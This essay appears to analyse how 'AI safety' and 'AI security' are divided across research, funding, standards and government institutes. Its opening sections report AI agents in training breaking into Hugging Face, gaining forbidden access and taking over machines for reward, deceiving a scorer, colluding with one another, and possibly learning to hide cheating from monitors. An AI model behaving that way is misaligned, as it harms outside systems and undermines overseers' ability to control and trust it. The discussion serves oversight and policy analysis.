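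Both cases support planning for the worst a system might do. AISI now recommends that testers assume a capable model may try to exceed its instructions, and that they limit in advance what it could do. More generally, some researchers now plan for a model as they would for an untrusted insider.

Planning for AI systems that act like attackers has to allow for agents that help one another. Some of OpenAI's agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the rest. METR describes an exchange in which one agent hesitated to end its run early, and another pressed it to keep its promise because the results could save hundreds of others. A developer who assumed that each agent would pursue only its own score would have underestimated what the agents could do together.

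### Are these still accidents of training?

Some people will reply that none of this changes the classification, because training produced the behaviour, the developers did not want it, and the proper remedy is better training. On this view, the Hugging Face breach was large-scale reward hacking, and calling the agents attackers only obscures the mistake that caused their behaviour.

OpenAI's own investigation gives this reply considerable support. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and earned a reward. In another, an agent had to set the time on a social media post, but the website offered no way to do so. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and also earned a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research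 model. The more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents also rose sharply.

Some remedies look straightforward. OpenAI could remove impossible tasks, stop rewarding break-ins and give clearer instructions. In preliminary experiments after the breach, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses with its public products could make agents over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task.

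A hundredfold improvement would be excellent for most accidents, but it may not be enough for attacks. If 3 percent of 30,000 agents would otherwise attack an outside system, the improvement would reduce the number of attackers from 900 to about nine. But if one of those nine finds a way out and tells other agents, the number may soon grow. Changes like these make attacks rarer, but how much the remaining attackers can do depends on how well the agents are contained.

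Developers also can't correct behaviour they haven't noticed. OpenAI found many of these problems only after the breach, when it searched the records of millions of earlier runs. It says the size of its training runs makes it hard to ensure that every task can be solved as intended. It also wants models that persist with difficult problems and find clever shortcuts, so good work is hard to distinguish from cheating. Removing impossible tasks would not have prevented all the misbehaviour at AISI either, since some of its agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

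It may also be hard to tell whether new training has worked. A model that OpenAI penalises for cheating might stop, or it might learn to cheat where nobody checks. METR noticed that the agents wrote in their reasoning about deceiving the scorer and did not seem to try to hide it. This may be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on that reasoning. If the company began to penalise suspicious thoughts, it might remove the best evidence of bad behaviour without changing the behaviour.

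No one outside OpenAI has confirmed its explanation. METR's agreed investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour, and whether a developer's planned remedies would address the cause. OpenAI has published enough to make its account plausible, but it also has an interest in the cause being one it can fix.

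The reply is probably right about where the behaviour came from and who should be held responsible for it. It is less convincing as a guide to defence, because a failure that begins as an accident may still have to be stopped like an attack. OpenAI is changing how it trains models, but it is also isolating its tests more strictly and monitoring agents' reasoning as they work. It believes the new monitoring would have alerted its staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face cannot retrain OpenAI's models, so it has to make its own systems harder to break into.

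## Whether researchers work in separate safety and security groups

Researchers have measured how often people in AI safety work with people in AI ethics, which studies harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy and includes most work on fairness. Hardly anyone has measured how often safety researchers work with people in AI security. Studies of the published literature usually count research on attacks as AI safety, which leaves no separate security group to compare.

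### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied co-authorship in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025 and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to reject papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

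Roytburg and Miller also used the keywords to label papers. They counted the 2,874 papers that matched only safety keywords as pure safety, the 2,959 that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the 609 that matched both as mixed. They labeled each author based on that author's papers, then built a network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers.

In one study of AI safety and AI ethics research, 83.1 percent of collaborations were between authors in the same field. The study's other percentages imply about 2.8 collaborations between two safety authors, and 2.1 between two ethics authors, for every one between the fields. Safety authors therefore filled about 55 percent of the places in these partnerships. If people had chosen co-authors regardless of field, about half of the collaborations (0.55² + 0.45²) would have been within a field.

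The method probably exaggerates the separation. Two people who wrote the same two papers automatically get the same label, so some co-authors match simply because they share papers. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks that had randomly shuffled labels or randomly rewired connections, but both procedures break the link between sharing a paper and sharing a label, so the comparison doesn't correct for this.

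The two fields also overlap more than the 83 percent figure suggests. Of the 4,564 authors, 2,328 were mixed, meaning they had written both safety and ethics papers. Someone who has written only safety papers cannot have co-written one with someone who has written only ethics papers, so collaborations between the fields must involve mixed authors. The published percentages have no separate category for mixed authors, which suggests that the calculation counted each of them under either safety or ethics.

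Safety and ethics authors were also farther apart in the co-authorship network than they would have been with random labels. A chain of up to five co-authorships connected 16.9 percent of pairs made up of a safety author and an ethics author, compared with 21.5 percent under random labels. But such chains connected only 15.0 percent of pairs of ethics authors, compared with 23.6 percent of pairs of safety authors, so an ethics author was slightly more likely to have a short connection to a safety author than to another ethics author. With chains of up to seven, the gap between the fields was no longer statistically significant.

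The 1 percent of authors with the most collaborators, about 46 people, were on 58.0 percent of the shortest chains between safety and ethics, and the top 5 percent were on 88.1 percent. Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the fields depends on a handful of brokers. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations within a field rose to 90.7 percent. However, with the field labels shuffled, the top 1 percent were still on 52.9 percent of the chains and the top 5 percent on 86.4 percent. These people would connect almost any two groups in the network, so their importance is little evidence of anything specific to safety and ethics.

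These results don't measure how separately safety and security researchers work. The safety keywords include "jailbreaking", "prompt injection" and "red teaming", so a jailbreak specialist who writes a paper with an alignment researcher would normally count as one safety researcher working with another. The instructions to the language model excluded work on traditional cybersecurity. One of the 12 conferences is about secure and trustworthy machine learning, and 112 of its 130 papers passed the filters, but these were also classified as safety, ethics or mixed. The data doesn't include the main computer security conferences, such as the USENIX Security Symposium.

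### Earlier maps of the field

Older studies counted topics or citations. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety: state of the field through quantitative lens*, searched three databases for work published from 1985 to 2019, adjusting their queries until about 90 percent of sampled results were relevant. Interpretability contributed most to the field's growth. Adversarial robustness and AI ethics also grew strongly, as did value alignment, though from a much lower level. Few papers dealt with reward hacking or with whether people can interrupt a system.

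Juric and his co-authors searched for work on adversarial robustness with just the query "adversarial examples", and classed the results as technical AI safety. Their queries for fairness and value alignment also required the word "ethics", which a technical paper might never use. The results are therefore better for showing that a topic grew than for comparing the sizes of topics. They also don't show whether the same people worked on several topics.

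For a 2022 CSET brief, Helen Toner and Ashwin Acharya searched a map that groups scientific papers into clusters by how they cite one another. They looked for clusters in which at least 5 percent of papers contained a safety keyword, then read titles and samples of abstracts and kept eight clusters, with 15,197 papers in total. Three clusters were mainly about robustness (6,154 papers), two about interpretability (5,004) and three about reward learning, in which a system infers what people want (4,039).

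One robustness cluster, with 4,406 papers, was almost entirely about adversarial examples and accounted for 72 percent of the robustness papers. This is some evidence that attack research had become a literature of its own, since its papers cited one another enough to form a cluster. But Toner and Acharya searched for "adversarial example" and "machine learning security", and left out "distributional shift" because people use that term in so many areas of machine learning. Work on accidental shifts may have been scattered across clusters they never examined.

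They also found a cluster of 1,268 works on the future of AI. Its most cited works included Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and Amodei and colleagues' "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The citations therefore grouped "Concrete Problems" with books on superintelligence rather than with the papers on adversarial examples. In this map, work on long-term risk was separate from most technical research on robustness.

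Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed. They searched two databases in November 2023, followed references from 11 influential papers, and read and labelled what they found. They identified eight types of risk, of which noise and outliers in data was the most common and adversarial attacks the sixth most common. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which included work on existential risk and on systems that resist correction.

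Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is much broader than existential risk. That is true of the papers they reviewed, but their search favoured this result. They searched for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" matches many ordinary papers on noisy data. They acknowledge that they left out most preprints and all online forums, where much of the discussion of long-term risk takes place. They also had no search term for security, so they would have missed a paper on "secure" machine learning that used none of the three words.

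They then mapped which terms occurred together in titles and abstracts. Adversarial attacks and defences formed one cluster, and supervised learning, including robustness to noise and outliers, formed another. These clusters resemble the split between the two kinds of robustness research, but they group terms rather than researchers, and one person can write both kinds of paper. Nicholas Carlini, for instance, co-wrote both "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" and the 2025 tests of defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

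Studies that start from security can miss work on safety. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) draws on papers cited in 37 surveys of AI security, and acknowledges that this may not fully capture work on safety and alignment. The sample suits the paper's purpose, which is to compare attack research with defence research. But it depends on what survey authors chose to cite, so it cannot show how many security researchers also work on safety.

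### What safety and ethics papers contain

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract. The study covers the same years as Roytburg and Miller's but defines safety more narrowly, limiting it to highly capable systems and to problems such as misalignment, misuse and loss of control. A second round removed papers that mentioned safety or ethics only in passing, leaving 2,182 safety papers and almost twice as many ethics papers (4,226). Roytburg and Miller found nearly equal numbers, mostly because they counted more work on robustness and explanation as safety.

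These totals are approximate. A second language model agreed with 85 percent of the decisions to keep or drop a paper in the second pass, but most papers were kept, so many of those agreements could have happened by chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.46). One of the two authors checked only the cases where the models disagreed, so mistakes that both models made could have gone unnoticed.

The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, when it passed the number of ethics papers, which was 1,213. General conferences on machine learning and language processing published 97.1 percent of the safety papers and 65.8 percent of the ethics papers. Researchers in the two fields therefore often attend the same conferences, even if they seldom write papers together. This weakens the hope, shared by Harding and Kirk-Giannini, that presenting both kinds of work at the same conferences would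 bring the fields together. Roytburg and Miller go further, proposing conference tracks that require technical and social scientists to write papers together.

Silva's categories also show why the separation between safety and ethics cannot substitute for one between safety and security. The table lists some of the larger subjects alongside the classification Lin and colleagues proposed.

| Subject | Papers | Class in Silva | Class in Lin and colleagues' scheme |
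|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | Safety | Safety |
| Alignment training | 398 | Safety | Safety |
| Red-teaming | 422 | Safety | Mostly security |
| Adversarial robustness | 127 | Safety | Security |
| Privacy | 949 | Ethics | Security |
| Fairness and discrimination | 1,778 | Ethics | Safety |

On a rough count, Lin and colleagues would move about 1,500 of the 6,408 papers to security, nearly two-thirds of them from ethics. Silva's rules put some attacks in a different class from the defences against them. For example, they class extracting training data from a large language model as safety and a training method that protects privacy as ethics. They put research on the robustness of narrow image classifiers in a separate reliability class, whether it deals with fog or with an attacker.

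### Present harms and future catastrophe

People often describe safety as concerned with future catastrophe and ethics as concerned with present harm. Roytburg and Miller trace the division between the two fields to this difference. Critics of long-term safety work say it takes money and attention away from people whom AI is already harming. Some engineers, in turn, complain that calls for "justice" are too vague to act on.

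Few safety papers deal directly with catastrophe. Silva counted 28, or 1.3 percent, whose main subject was controlling untrusted models, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. This probably understates the interest in catastrophe, because each paper has only one main subject, and someone who studies interpretability may hope to use it later to detect a deceptive system. Even so, most of the safety research at these conferences was about understanding, training and attacking existing models.

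Safety and ethics papers differ more in their methods than in their dates. Of the safety papers, 37.6 percent examined the inside of a model, compared with 2.2 percent of the ethics papers. Studies of people appeared in 1.1 percent of safety papers and 10.5 percent of ethics papers. Safety researchers mostly measure what models do, and only 11.3 percent of safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 77.8 percent of ethics abstracts. General references to "harmful content" or catastrophe did not count.

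Silva and Oduro, who are mainly concerned with anti-Black racism, found that none of the 2,182 safety abstracts named Black communities. This result follows partly from their definitions because, as they acknowledge, their rules usually assign bias in language models to ethics. They therefore also looked at the wording of 254 abstracts about race, regardless of how each paper was classified. Only three described the harm in terms of safety. Papers showing that filters for toxic language harm speakers of African American English described that harm as an ethical issue, although developers use such filters to make models safer.

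### Counting "safety" and "security"

Qi and colleagues searched Meta's 2023 technical report on its Llama 2 language models and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times. None of the five uses referred to the security of AI. They argue that such reports rarely discussed vulnerabilities to attack systematically.

How often a report uses the words "safety" and "security" is weak evidence by itself. A report can discuss attacks at length as "red-teaming", "adversarial prompts" or "jailbreaks" without using the word "security", and it can repeat "safety" dozens of times in headings and test names. A fairer comparison would count the tests that assume an attacker and look at how hard each attacker tried.

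Nobody seems to have repeated the word count on recent system cards. A new count would be even harder to interpret, because developers now test how well their models can hack other people's software, and "security" would often refer to those tests. The complaint no longer applies to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, because its jailbreak tests are systematic, but one card cannot show what the whole industry does.

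### Which division the evidence supports

The evidence is much stronger for a division between safety and ethics than for one between safety and security. The evidence for the first division is strongest on methods and the harms researchers mention, and weaker on collaboration because of how Roytburg and Miller labelled authors. The distinction between present harm and future catastrophe describes this division only loosely, but better than the distinction between accident and attack does. Safety and ethics both include work on accidents and work that Lin and colleagues would call security.

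Safety and security researchers may still form separate groups. The clusters of papers on adversarial examples suggest this, and Qi and colleagues believe that the two fields developed somewhat separately. They cite a 2021 workshop on security and safety in machine learning, whose organisers noted that the communities had different perspectives and called for more collaboration. The organisers were presumably well placed to notice a gap, but their call doesn't show how large it was or whether it has since narrowed.

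Another team could test fairly easily whether the groups are separate, because Roytburg and Miller have published their code and data. The team could add papers from the main computer security conferences and label each paper by whether it assumes an adversary, with a third label for work such as red-teaming that often serves both purposes. To avoid the problem with shared papers, it could label authors by their earlier work and then check whom they wrote with next. If alignment researchers and attack specialists worked together as often as chance would predict, it would be hard to argue that they form separate groups, even if the two kinds of problem still needed different tests.

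## How funders and governments use the distinction

Funders and governments separate safety from security more visibly than researchers do, because they have to write down what they will pay for and what they require. Two American funding programmes divided the work by whether there was an attacker. The British and American safety institutes both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025, and afterwards they used "security" largely to mean national security, which covers a different set of problems.

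### Two American programmes

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, planned to spend $20 million over two years on the safety of systems that include machine learning. Its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), argued that a fixed set of test examples gives only limited assurance about how a system will cope with new conditions. Applicants had to define safety precisely for their system, state the conditions under which it would hold, and provide rigorous evidence. The call also asked for tests based on "realistic (yet appropriately pessimistic)" surroundings.

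The NSF programme was meant to address crashes and wrong predictions, and also failures that are harder to notice. A model might remain confident in conditions unlike any in its training, or competently achieve something its designers never intended. The programme therefore covered distribution shift and reward hacking, which are large parts of robustness and value alignment. NSF excluded research on securing AI systems against adversaries.

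That exclusion follows the intent test. The method test would draw the boundary elsewhere, because testing under pessimistic conditions is already close to worst-case analysis. Suppose a team wanted to prove that a drone's vision system gives the right answer for every picture that differs from a known one by less than a set amount. The proof would apply equally to dust on the lens and an attacker's changes to the pixels, so the team could presumably have applied to NSF by describing the work as protection against dust.

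Open Philanthropy, a private funder, contributed $5 million and counted the grant as part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI. So some of the money for long-term AGI safety went to engineers who might never have described their work that way.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, funded the work that NSF later excluded. DARPA (2019) introduced its Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme with the example of a stop sign that somebody had altered so that a self-driving car's software read it as a 45 mph speed limit. The agency called this an "acute safety challenge", although GARD was about deliberate deception. The phrase is reasonable under the direction test, because the danger is to the people in the car.

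*Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception* describes DARPA's GARD programme, which aimed to find defences against broad categories of attack when most defences worked only against particular attacks. It also says that the usual measures of robustness were simplistic and might have little to do with security. The programme instead tested defences in realistic scenarios, using a shared platform called Armory. Researchers from IBM, Google Research and other organisations made Armory public, along with other tools and training materials.

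Together, the two agencies would have paid for research on both a stop sign covered in snow and one covered in a vandal's stickers. Neither programme seems to have made new grants after 2024. NSF announced awards of $10.9 million, which ExecutiveGov reports went to 11 projects. Its last deadline for proposals was in January 2024, and it has since archived the programme. GARD was due to wind down in the 2024 fiscal year. According to DefenseScoop (2024), DARPA passed some of GARD's tools to the Chief Digital and AI Office, which promotes the use of AI across the Defense Department.

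NSF later gave $250,000 for a National Academies workshop on AI security, which NSF's *Toward a Research Agenda for Securing Artificial Intelligence* calls an "emerging discipline". That is a small sum beside $20 million, but NSF also funds cybersecurity research in general, so the two figures are a poor guide to its priorities. It may have left attacks out of the safety programme because other programmes could fund research on them.

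### Standards and laws

Writers of standards have to cover both safety and security, and they have tended to put them side by side. In 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. As Qi and colleagues describe it, the framework treats safety and security as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI. It refers readers to fields such as transport and healthcare for advice on safety, and to NIST's existing Cybersecurity Framework for advice on security.

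Safety and security are two of the framework's seven characteristics. Fairness is another, so an organisation using it would not treat fairness as part of safety. Robustness comes under validity and reliability. Value alignment has no heading of its own, which is less surprising given that the guide is meant for banks and hospitals as well as AI laboratories.

The European Union's AI Act, a binding law adopted in 2024, covers both robustness and cybersecurity in a single article. Article 15 applies to high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. These systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether in the system or its surroundings. They must also be resilient to attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter how they behave, and the article mentions poisoned training data and adversarial examples.

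Article 15's division is close to the intent test, with accidents under robustness and attacks under cybersecurity. But the Act also treats one kind of bias as a robustness problem. If a system keeps learning after its release, Article 15 requires its developers to address the risk that biased outputs will become inputs and distort later decisions. Fairness researchers usually study this kind of feedback as a cause of discrimination.

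The division is less clear for general-purpose models. For the most powerful of these, Article 55 lists adversarial testing separately from the duty to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. A company might therefore record its work on adversarial examples under cybersecurity for one product and its jailbreak tests under model evaluation for another. It is also debatable whether a paying customer who jailbreaks a chatbot is an "unauthorised third party", since the company has authorised the customer to use it.

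These inconsistencies probably matter less than the NSF exclusion did. A company that has to meet both duties in Article 15 must address the attacks, however it classifies them.

### Britain renames its institute

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute (AISI). In its press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government said the new name reflected the institute's focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of AI.

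The release also says that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", while Kyle says in the same document that its work "won't change". Both statements can be true only if the institute had not focused on bias before. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, took that position, saying that it had concentrated on security from the start. The press treated the announcement as a real change, as in the headline of McKeon (2025), *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech*. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, said he was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

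Ten days later the minister gave a fuller explanation in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons committee on science and technology. Kyle (2025) wrote that other programmes in his department were dealing with bias, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on discrimination by AI systems. So the government was still paying for some fairness research, but had decided it belonged in a different office.

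Citing the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, Kyle also warned in his letter that danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. Danger from the models is the central worry of long-term AGI safety, and it falls within the security institute's remit even though the new name might seem to exclude it.

The British government's use of "security" therefore matched none of the three tests. A security engineer would include the theft of a company's model and might leave out a fraudster's use of an ordinary chatbot. Kyle counted fraud, weapons and loss of control as security issues because they could seriously harm the public or the state. Of the four research areas, only fairness clearly fell outside the institute's focus. The studies of published papers also found the clearest division roughly there, between safety and ethics.

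### Alignment at a security institute

AISI kept using both "safety" and "security" in its grant schemes. Within three weeks of the renaming, it opened a Challenge Fund with grants of up to £200,000 for research on what the AI Security Institute's *Grants* calls "AI safety and security". The subjects included attempts to get past a model's safeguards and failures of AI in hospitals, financial markets and power grids. An older scheme to make society more resilient to AI failures kept "safety" in its title and supported 20 projects.

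AISI made a larger commitment to value alignment. In July 2025 it launched a fund of over £15 million for alignment research (AI Security Institute, *Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025). It asked applicants to develop ways of reducing "safety and security risks from misaligned AI systems" (AI Security Institute, *How to apply*), so they did not have to classify a misaligned system as one kind of risk or the other.

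By February 2026 the fund had grown to over £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and had awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries. *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the announcement from the institute's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, defines alignment as making AI systems act as people intend "without unintentional or harmful behaviours", a phrase that would fit most definitions of safety. The fund's advisers include Shafi Goldwasser, best known for her work in cryptography, a field that nearly always assumes an adversary.

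The department promised a second round for the summer of 2026. By August, AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* said that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely that year. AISI expects to offer other academic grants. The money already awarded shows that AISI remained interested in alignment after its name changed, but it doesn't guarantee that funding will continue at the same rate.

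### The American institute changes its name twice

The US AI Safety Institute had been part of NIST since 2023. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, but promised the centre would keep AI systems "secure to our national security standards".

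The new tasks were largely about security in some sense. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* lists voluntary standards for securing AI systems, tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and a search for backdoors in foreign models. A backdoor planted by a model's own developer is hard to classify with the direction test. The attacker built the system, so from the user's side the model is both the target of tampering and the source of the danger.

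An organisation's name appears to be a poor guide to what it studies. NIST's AI Safety Consortium, a group of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations, dropped "safety" from its name in 2026, but one of its six task groups still works on the bias and limitations of generative tools, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. The British government, by contrast, announced that its renamed institute would not focus on bias.

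In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cited a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House.

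By November CAISSI had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said anonymously that the White House had asked CAISSI's staff to report to it informally. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which carries this account, puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress the center's findings, while others think that reporting to the White House might bring it more influence and money. The center's independence and budget probably affect what it can find out more than the change from "safety" to "standards" did.

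The British institute was far more prominent by 30 November 2026, when its two directors published a letter that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, cited to a parliamentary committee the same day. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the directors as saying that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and may not be adequate for much more capable systems. They thought, with great uncertainty, that AI might improve faster than people's ability to control it. This concern was not new, since the AI Security Institute says its Alignment Project is meant to keep such systems under human control.

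Burnham also wanted an international agreement on AI in 2027, when Britain holds the G20 presidency. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four aims for the agreement, including human control of AI, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI away from "bad actors". The government called these aims AI safety, although keeping AI from bad actors is security under the intent test. AISI was to publish details of new international standards for discussion.

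### The case for separate labels

People who use "safety" to cover everything may find that others read it more narrowly. Qi and colleagues give the example of medical devices. American rules already required manufacturers to manage risks when designing a product, but in 2014 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) still had to issue guidance to make sure they explicitly considered cybersecurity. Congress made this a legal requirement in 2022.

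A maker could have met the older rules and still missed an attack. Engineers designing an insulin pump might check that it gives the right dose when the battery is low or a nurse presses the wrong button, but never check whether a stranger with a radio could change the dose. The harm to the patient would be the same, and a broad reading of "risk" would include such an attack. In practice, according to Qi and colleagues, risk assessments did not cover security until there was an explicit instruction to include it.

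Translation adds to the problem, because Russian and Chinese each have one common word for both safety and security (*bezopasnost* and *anquan*). This complicated American efforts to share nuclear expertise with other countries. The United States was often willing to share methods for preventing accidents but more reluctant to share security measures, which could reveal weaknesses in its own defences. Since a literal translation did not distinguish the two subjects, both sides had to specify which one they meant.

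Qi and colleagues, drawing on work by Jeffrey Ding, expect similar trouble with AI. American diplomats might propose an agreement on "AI safety" that includes defence against attackers. Their counterparts, who are used to treating safety and security separately in other industries, could be surprised that it covers security. Using different Chinese words for the two ideas, as Zhao proposes, would help if negotiators on all sides adopted them.

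The nuclear comparison also gives a practical reason for handling some information differently. Other countries would benefit if a laboratory published a training method that makes a model's medical advice more reliable, but publishing a working jailbreak for a model that can explain how to make a virus would also help criminals. Some safety research is risky to share too, because a detailed account of how an agent accidentally escaped from a test could help someone cause an escape deliberately.

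### Problems without an owner

Separate labels can leave nobody responsible for a problem on the boundary. For example, if an attacker poisoned one ethnic group's hospital records in Britain, the officials who fund research on bias might reasonably pass the problem on as a cyberattack, and AISI might reasonably pass it on as a case of bias. The National Cyber Security Centre might well take it up, but somebody would have to recognise the attack first.

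OpenAI's experience before the Hugging Face breach is closer to a real case, because staff treated the early signs as a network problem. If the same people had also been responsible for the agents' behaviour, they might have connected the two sooner.

Putting both subjects in one organization does not solve this by itself. AISI has both alignment researchers and attack researchers, yet agents in its own tests acted against outsiders in the summer of 2026. Merging everything would not be sensible either, since the two kinds of work require different skills.

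The medical-device case suggests that it is better to make one organisation responsible for both safety and security. The FDA asked the makers it already regulated for safety to consider attacks as well, rather than leaving cybersecurity to a separate agency that they could ignore. NIST and the EU similarly list the two subjects separately but expect one organisation to deal with both. The separate labels let a reviewer see whether anyone has considered attackers, and the shared responsibility reduces the chance that a problem will be left for another office to handle.

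The equivalent for research funding would be a programme that accepts work on both safety and security, or two programmes that agree in advance who pays for proposals on the boundary. NSF's call for proposals gave applicants no such assurance. Researchers studying resistance to both dust and attackers might have had to describe their project differently to two agencies, and a project with no military use might have appealed to neither.

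### Who is liable when safeguards are missing or broken

An injured person who sues an AI company in the United States will often have to show that the company did not take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Qi and colleagues think the difference between a safety failure and a security failure could affect both points, though they stress that the law is unsettled.

A company that released a chatbot with no safeguards could be held liable for a resulting injury. If a user deliberately broke through good safeguards, the company could argue that the user's act came between its conduct and the injury.

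The reply will not always work. American courts sometimes hold a business responsible for another person's crime if the business should have expected it and guarded against it, as when a hotel fails to repair a broken lock and a burglar gets in. AISI has a record of finding jailbreaks, so AI companies can hardly say they did not expect them.

That record also helps the companies, because if skilled testers can break every model, a company can argue that no reasonable care would have stopped the attack. Qi and colleagues quote the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who finds it "unclear what a reasonableness standard should or would look like" for the security of AI in operation. Hotels know what counts as a working lock, but the AI industry has not agreed on an equivalent for chatbots.

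NIST's framework might eventually help supply one, even though it is voluntary, because courts can look at what an industry's own guidance recommends. A company with thorough records of its safety tests but none about attackers would then have an obvious gap to explain.

A court would also have to decide what counts as breaking through a safeguard. Someone who writes a program to search for a weakness has clearly broken through one. Someone who gets the same answer by adding "for a novel I'm writing" has also got round a refusal, but a safeguard that is so easy to get round may not be much better than none. Qi and colleagues contrast two situations at opposite ends of a range, and most real cases probably lie between them.

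The breach of Hugging Face fits neither, because OpenAI had switched off the filters itself and no user broke through any safeguards. OpenAI also could not argue that its test led to harm only because a criminal chose to act. A court case would probably be about whether OpenAI had contained the agents carefully enough and responded properly to the warnings in the weeks before.
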